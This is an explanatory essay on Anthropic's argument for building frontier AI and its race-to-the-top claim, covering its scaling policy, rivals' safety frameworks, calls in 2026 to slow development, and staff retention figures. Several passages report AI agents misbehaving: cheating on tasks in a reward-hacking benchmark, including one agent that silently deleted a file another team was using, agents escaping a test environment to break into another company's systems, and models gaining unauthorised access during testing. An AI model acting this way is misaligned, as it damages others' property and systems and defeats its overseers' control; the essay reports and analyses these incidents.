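# Anthropic's race-to-the-top argument and whether its safety reputation attracts talent

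## Why does Anthropic say a safety-minded company should build frontier AI?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets the board weigh a public mission against returns to investors, as Billy Perrigo explained in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME.

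Work on AI falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, such as writing, coding or playing games. Safety research aims to make the systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Some work is hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes a chatbot both less harmful and easier to sell, and researchers still argue about which kind it is. Anthropic counts it as safety research.

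Anthropic does both kinds on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its founders think such models could one day cause a catastrophe, but they have given two arguments for building them anyway. The research argument is that nobody can make powerful systems safe without having them to study. The race-to-the-top argument is that a careful company that also competes well can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. People often conflate the two arguments, but they rest on different premises and require different things of Anthropic.

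### The research argument

The main statement of the research argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay from March of that year. Reduced to its steps, the argument goes:

1. Rapid progress is likely, because AI systems improve predictably as developers put more computation into training them.
2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably.
3. Safety research makes slow progress without close contact with the systems it studies.
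4. Small models will not do as stand-ins for large ones.
5. So some institution must both have large models and put safety first.

Estimates of growth in computation support the claim about progress. Anthropic estimates that the language model GPT-3 used about 250 times more computation than its predecessor, GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times more than GPT-3. The company expected a further increase of about 1,000 times within five years. It concluded that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was above 10%. This threshold is deliberately low because the argument needs only a serious chance of rapid progress.

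Anthropic used a chess analogy for its claim about reliability. People who train a system more competent than themselves are like a novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

The claim about small models carries the most weight, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth.
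- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

I would not give these equal weight when judging how close to the frontier Anthropic has to be.

A method such as debate needs a model above some level of competence, and a model that is competent enough today will still be competent enough after the frontier has moved on. Learning how behaviour changes with size takes a range of models, most of them old. Only studying the dangers that first appear near human level, and proving that they are real, requires the newest systems. For part of its own research, Anthropic planned to deliberately train deceptive tendencies into small models, and it ruled out doing so in models capable of serious harm.

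The conclusion also doesn't show that "some institution" must be a new one. In a footnote, Anthropic argues that outsiders who can only query a finished model cannot do the necessary work, such as studying its inner workings or retraining it. But a safety team inside an existing developer could. The case for a new company therefore depends on an unstated premise that no existing developer took safety seriously enough, which is what the founders had concluded about OpenAI.

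The other gap concerns selling the models. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Anthropic's essay asked what the public release of Claude was for, and suggested that if the answer was money, the company should say so. The answer probably is money, given the cost of training. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one co-founder recalls arguing for a nonprofit that would do only safety research, and giving way after facing the practical constraints.

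Anthropic admits the main risk of its plan, which is that research with a safety motive may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it argues that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It calls the choice a balancing act and does not estimate how large either risk is. It lists some restraints, including its general practice of not publishing capabilities research and its plan to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain thresholds only if it could meet safety standards.

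### Three scenarios

The strength of the research argument depends on how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic says it does not know, and describes three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. The remaining problems are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly help AI's benefits arrive sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers.

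In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In that case, Anthropic would identify the dangers and develop and spread safe ways to train powerful systems.

In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, and so must not build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques fail and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. If the problem looked nearly hopeless, the effort might go into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

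Anthropic expects to matter most in the intermediate scenario, where the argument for building frontier AI is strongest. It is harder to defend in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic notes that the worst cases may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a developer might learn that it should not have built a system only by building it. Anthropic says it will assume that the pessimistic scenario may be the real one until there is enough evidence against it. Yet Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he would want "very strong evidence" before warning governments of a clear and present danger, and that a warning at that time would not be credible. That leaves a wide range of evidence that would neither rule out the pessimistic scenario nor justify a warning, and within that range a company keeps building.

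### The race to the top

The 2023 essay hints at the race-to-the-top argument but doesn't use the phrase or develop the argument in full. It expresses hope of spreading safe training methods, and suggests that if safety work makes models more valuable, other developers may have a reason to invest in it. It also warns that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

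Six months later Anthropic did use the phrase, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development and release of more capable models to safeguards. It hoped that other developers would adopt the same standard, so that competition would push them all to solve safety problems. A later post by Anthropic (2026) defines the race to the top as one in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

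Amodei described the mechanism at length in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. A company adopts a good practice and does well, and customers, the public and potential recruits come to like the practice. Rivals then copy it, either because they admire it or to avoid looking irresponsible. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's founders add the regulatory environment to these pressures. Presumably a regulator finds it easier to demand a safeguard once a successful company has shown that it works.

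Amodei's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One of Anthropic's first teams worked on it, led by the co-founder Chris Olah, and the company published the results although they had no commercial use for years. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei says he told them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. He says interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. Anthropic lost an advantage and, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, had to invent something others were not yet doing. The race to the top therefore needs a steady supply of new practices. This is Amodei's own account, and even if the order of events is right, rivals might have taken up the field without Anthropic.

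Amodei wants this mechanism to replace what he sees as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game theory problem, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei told Perrigo that AI companies face the same problem because the market rewards risk-taking and punishes responsible behaviour.

In 2022 Anthropic, then about 50 people, had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it. Perrigo reports that Dario Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had also been unsure of the model's safety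 properties. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspects it was right but calls it "not totally clear-cut". The decision is good evidence that Anthropic was then willing to give up money for caution, but other companies did not follow its example.

### When copying pays

A game with invented numbers shows why only some practices spread. Companies A and B each earn 10, and a safety practice costs 3. If only one company adopts it, the other releases its products faster and takes business worth 2 from the adopter. Accidents hurt the whole industry, so each company expects to lose 4 if neither adopts the practice, 2 if one does, and nothing if both do.

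Suppose first that nobody outside the companies cares about safety, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. If A adopts the practice, B earns 7 by copying it and 10 by skipping it. If A skips it, B earns 3 by adopting it alone and 6 by skipping it too. B therefore does better by skipping it in either case. The same is true for A, so both skip it and earn 6 when they could have earned 7 by both adopting it.

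Now suppose that customers and recruits do care, and that a company which adopts the practice alone wins 5 from its rival.

| Who adopts the practice | Earnings of A and B, no reward for safety | Earnings of A and B, reward of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Only A | 3 and 10 | 8 and 5 |
| Both | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |

With the reward, A gains by going first, from 6 to 8, and B then gains by copying A, from 5 to 7. A drops to 7 when B catches up, which is the lost advantage Amodei describes, but that is still more than the 6 it started with.

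With these numbers, B does better by copying whenever the reward is larger than the cost of the practice. If the cost rises from 3 to 7, as it might for a long delay in releasing a model, B goes back to skipping, because it would earn 3 by copying and 5 by skipping. Holding back Claude was a high-cost practice like this. It also earned little reward, because Anthropic had no public product for safety-minded customers to switch to. Anthropic now expects a pause to work the same way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

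B can also pretend to copy the practice. If outsiders cannot tell whether B really follows it, B can announce it without slowing down, lose no customers and earn 10. Amodei replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. That may be true of recruits, who talk to people inside the companies, but customers have a harder time checking how well a developer guards its models against theft.

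Amodei himself says that if three companies out of five are safe, the other two can still do the damage, so he concludes that the industry needs regulation. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler calls this the "adoption problem", meaning that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough.

### The missing incentives

Andy Matuschak raised some of these complaints about the 2023 essay early on, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes last updated in April 2023. He objected that the company had said nothing about anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all have enormous reasons to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and how it would affect them.

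Matuschak was nearly right about the text's treatment of other labs, which amounts to little more than the hints described above. The race-to-the-top argument later supplied an answer, since customers, recruits and regulators would give other labs reasons to take notice. But the argument makes his objection about Anthropic's own incentives harder to answer. It works only if Anthropic succeeds commercially, so it gives the company a principled reason to want what its investors want anyway. Amodei grants part of this, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody can trust AI companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own. For Anthropic, he pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The trust is a check on the commercial incentives but doesn't remove them.

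### Near the frontier, or ahead of it?

The research argument doesn't require Anthropic to have the best model. The concern in the 2023 essay is that safety researchers could be stuck *far behind* the frontier. A company a few months behind the leader still has full access to its own models and can examine them however it likes. Outsiders can do some of the same work on models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The closer these models are to the frontier, the weaker the research case for training new ones.

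Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that until AI can do the work of human researchers, "staying close to the frontier is perhaps our top priority", subject to possibly very demanding safety constraints. He argued that if a training run failed or the company missed a technical shift, it would lose most of its chance to contribute. He stressed that these were his own views and that most colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

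Bowman also gives a reason for staying close to the frontier that is missing from the 2023 essay. He expects AI systems to do much of the later safety research. If so, labs will use their newest models to do research as well as study them, and a lab with weaker models will have less capable research help. This makes falling behind a greater disadvantage, but a lab still doesn't need to be first.

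The race-to-the-top argument works only if the safer company's product is about as good as its rivals', because customers won't switch to it otherwise, and rivals copy companies that succeed. Bowman wants Anthropic to show, "at or near the frontier", that safety is commercially practical. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's founders go further and say the company has to be competitive and, in some cases, lead the industry.

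In practice, a company can hardly aim for a close second place, because training a model takes months and no developer knows exactly what its rivals are about to release. In March 2024, a year after publishing its essay, Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as, by some measures, the most capable AI system publicly available at the time.

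## Have rivals followed Anthropic on safety?

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, rivals should adopt safety practices because Anthropic did, and keep them even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Dates can show whether a rival acted after Anthropic, but its motives are harder to establish. The RSP is the best place to start, since Anthropic published it partly so that others would copy it.

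### Who copied the RSP?

Anthropic issued the first RSP on 19 September 2023. The policy requires the company to have stricter safeguards in place against misuse of a model and theft of its weights if the model reaches a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank because it could not yet tell what more capable models would require.

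OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says that both companies acted "within a few months" of the RSP, though DeepMind took eight. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did, and say that many of them modelled theirs on the RSP.

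The order of events therefore fits the prediction, but the cause is less clear because governments were asking for much the same thing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that February, 17 months after the first RSP. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, cites that delay as a sign that the race to the top is slow. But the date suggests that Meta published its framework more to keep its promise to governments than to respond to a competitor.

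OpenAI is a better example of imitation, since it published its framework five months before the Seoul summit. Government pressure is also a weaker explanation for what the frameworks contain than for why companies published them. The central idea of Anthropic's RSP was to tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and the pledge companies later made to governments at Seoul also included thresholds. Anthropic probably influenced the content of the frameworks, while governments influenced how many companies wrote one and when.

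Rivals' early copies of the RSP predate the laws requiring such frameworks, so those laws can't have caused them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts these laws among the RSP's successes, and Williams and Freund agree that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for them. That is an achievement for the race to the top, which was supposed to work partly through regulators. But once the law requires a framework, publishing one no longer shows that a company is following Anthropic's example rather than obeying the law.

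Publishing a framework takes little effort. Anthropic's more demanding example is its ASL-3 safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have built similar classifiers, but doesn't name them. A developer that feared being blamed for a biological attack would have good reason to build one even without Anthropic's example.

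### The end of the pause commitment

The most demanding promise in the RSP was that Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

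One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models had come out. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

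Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME a competitive reason for the change, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

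Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments were already conditional, and say they had thought a real pause unlikely.

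Many people had understood the promise differently. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post about the change, concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards and goes higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, but protection against theft by states, formerly a commitment, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

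The invented game in the previous section would predict this outcome. In 2023 a promise to pause barely constrained Anthropic, because no model was near the thresholds that would trigger a pause. By 2026 the promise was becoming a real constraint, no competitor had accepted a similar one, and Anthropic withdrew its promise. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, had warned in Perrigo's 2024 profile that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic would say that it withdrew to stay in the race for the sake of safety research. Which motive was at work makes little difference to the question of whether competition can sustain a safety practice that burdens the company adopting it.

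Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy will give other companies an excuse to weaken their commitments further. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised the same concern in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

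Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because of these documents and partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

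The record on those goals is mixed so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards. Anthropic completed the system in October 2026, almost three months early. But in May it had postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from 15 May to 30 September and decided against setting a new goal on data retention.

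Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to making a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective than its own. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to copy it. However, the commitment applies only where Anthropic can match the safeguard at a similar cost, so it is weakest for the most expensive safeguards.

### Faults that customers notice

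In his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025, Adler had already given a general reason to expect this pattern. When a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it. Once one company has found a fix, its competitors face pressure to find one too. This pressure is much weaker for dangers that no customer has yet experienced, such as a stolen model or a system that would help build a weapon.

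Competition also does not solve Adler's adoption problem, because the least careful developer may determine the risk for everyone, however good the best one becomes. He therefore wants to pair the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices for every frontier developer.

Recent test results allow a partial check of whether rivals have followed Anthropic on safety. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one case, an agent had to free up space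 in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, ranking only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lower. The table shows some of the results.

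| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Competition should be effective at reducing cheating on ordinary work, because customers will notice damage such as a lost file. Two companies have largely controlled it. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. OpenAI's low rates don't protect a business that uses either of those models. Results also vary widely among Google's models, so even a developer that can build a fairly honest agent may offer others that cheat most of the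 time. Some of that gap may close as newer models replace older ones.

These numbers support Adler's worry about the floor, but they are weak evidence of whether rivals followed Anthropic. OpenAI's best model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's best, and a single round of tests can't show which company worked on the problem first. OpenAI also had its own reason to work on it. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

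### Calls for a slower pace

That break-in was one of two reasons Amodei gave for changing his position on speed. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about that summer.

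Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The company attributed them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. That is how a race to the top should begin, although Amodei also called on governments to make other companies do the same. His other two proposals depend on agreement among developers or governments.

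OpenAI also wanted an agreement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Companies would not go below an agreed value until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity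 fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the general idea. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up.

The Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with two objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the numbers. A limit on loss would also restrict only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Companies could respond with more reinforcement learning, which comes later and rewards a model for outputs that score well, and Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5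 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan, unlike OpenAI, discussed outside checks. His objections concern how to write a shared limit, and he did not reject the idea of having one.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, combined an outline for legislation with a list of voluntary steps:

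- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment.
- It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one model.
- It gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported.
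- It will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, but it was now doing something close to pausing. Investors didn't seem to object. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though a single day's trading can have many causes.

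OpenAI may have made a similar sacrifice earlier. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models, "at a real competitive cost". So both companies have recently accepted delays despite the competitive disadvantage, which the prisoner's dilemma would not predict. But the frightening events of the summer explain this at least as well as pressure from recruits or customers.

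On the whole, late 2026 looks more like a search for agreement than a race to the top. In a race to the top, a company adopts a practice because it benefits, without having to negotiate. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking for limits on the pace of development that bind everyone. Amodei still defends the race to the top as a way to spread good practices by example and through "market-like forces", but he also wants legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted.

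It is unclear whether the companies will accept binding rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

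The embedded evaluators are the new practice that rivals might most plausibly copy from Anthropic, because they are intrusive and Anthropic adopted them first. But the White House soon recommended similar steps to the whole industry, in an accord that Amodei welcomed. If OpenAI and Google now let evaluators in, it will be hard to tell whether they are imitating Anthropic or responding to political pressure, just as it was with the safety frameworks.

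## Do people join and stay at Anthropic because of safety?

Recruits can help drive the race to the top only if they choose Anthropic because of safety. The company now has other attractions, including high pay, a popular product and shares that have multiplied in value.

### What people said when they joined

Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part.

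Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had their own vision of how to build AI carefully, and he thought it was unproductive to keep arguing over someone else's. He said they did not leave over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

The safety motive and the personal one are hard to separate, because part of the conflict was about whether Altman should control powerful AI. Amodei had long feared that Altman would, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by The Information. Amodei's worries about safety also predate the split. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team feared that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and their concern delayed a $1 billion Microsoft investment for months.

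Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who took a junior role at the company, recalls that a co-founder took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well and said that serious people in Washington trusted him. Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. This is one man's memory, but it plausibly describes a choice driven by safety. It also shows why it matters what recruits would otherwise have done, since Vendrov had been considering a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team.

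Three well-known researchers with OpenAI backgrounds joined in 2024, and their reasons differed.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until he resigned in May, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. On 28 May he wrote that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the Superalignment mission". The *'Anthropic' directory*, an online collection of links about the company, preserves the post.

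John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. He wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. But he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months, then joined a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

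Durk Kingma, another OpenAI co-founder, who had since worked at Google, announced in October that he was joining Anthropic. He said that its approach to developing AI matched his own beliefs and that he looked forward to working with former colleagues.

Leike is the clearest case of someone choosing Anthropic over a rival because of safety. Schulman chose it partly for the kind of work he would do, and said he could have done alignment research at OpenAI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined from a grant-maker, also gave a mission-based reason in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. These statements are useful, but they come from a few prominent people, and people who change jobs for equity rarely say so publicly.

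### Who stays at Anthropic?

The best-known numbers come from the venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (May 2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of each company's hires were still there two years later. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were also 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

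SignalFire warns that LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, may contain errors or incomplete dates. Anthropic's 80% is also based on a small group. It covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*), so the group was probably not much larger than 100. In a group of 100, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind would be two people.

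Anthropic's 13-point lead over OpenAI in retention is too big to dismiss as chance. But OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and that upheaval may have led people to leave regardless of what they thought of Anthropic. DeepMind's retention rate may partly reflect its noncompete clauses, which reportedly kept some researchers on full pay for 6 to 12 months before they could join a rival. Such clauses would discourage some researchers from leaving and delay the departure of others.

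SignalFire did not mention safety when it explained Anthropic's success. It credited researchers' autonomy, a culture that welcomes unconventional thinkers, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers. It also said some movement from DeepMind to Anthropic was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

The news article *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) repeated SignalFire's explanations and added that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. Its evidence was Leike's move to Anthropic. The article also named two former Google researchers who had moved there, but gave no safety motive for either.

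Two months after its study, SignalFire published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. The article called the company's mission its strongest attraction and reported that 88% of candidates offered technical jobs accepted, compared with 95% of those offered sales and similar jobs. If safety were the main draw, one might expect technical candidates to accept more often. They may have accepted less often because they had more offers to choose from, but a recruiter's opinion isn't enough to establish that.

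The 2025 retention ranking is still the most recent. SignalFire (2026) found that the frontier labs had come to resemble the large technology companies, especially in their sales, marketing and design departments. The people in the 2025 figures joined a small research company full of safety enthusiasts, so their retention is weak evidence about the thousands hired since.

### Counting hires and leavers

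The British firm Zeki Data has more recent figures for technical staff. Its August 2026 study, described in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), covered 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. Zeki used public information and left out managers, executives and anyone in a non-technical role. One of its measures is the hires-to-leavers ratio, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves.

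| Company | Two-year retention, SignalFire | Hires per leaver in 2025, Zeki |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

DeepMind nearly matched Anthropic on retention but has the lowest ratio of hires to departures. The two measures cover different dates, and DeepMind has had a bad year, but the ratio also depends heavily on how fast a company is hiring. Suppose two firms with 1,000 employees each lose 100 in a year. If one hires 1,000 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 and 2, even though their staff are equally likely to leave.

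Anthropic's technical workforce has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by 97%, so faster growth explains part of the gap between their ratios of hires to leavers. A rough correction is possible using the same figures. Anthropic hires 22 people for each one who leaves, a net gain of 21, so growth of 152% implies that it loses about 7% of its starting headcount in a year (152 divided by 21). OpenAI has a net gain of 4.7 people for each one who leaves, which implies a loss of about 21% (97 divided by 4.7). These estimates assume that each company grew in 2025 at its average rate, which may be wrong. Still, OpenAI seems to lose technical staff at closer to three times Anthropic's rate than four.

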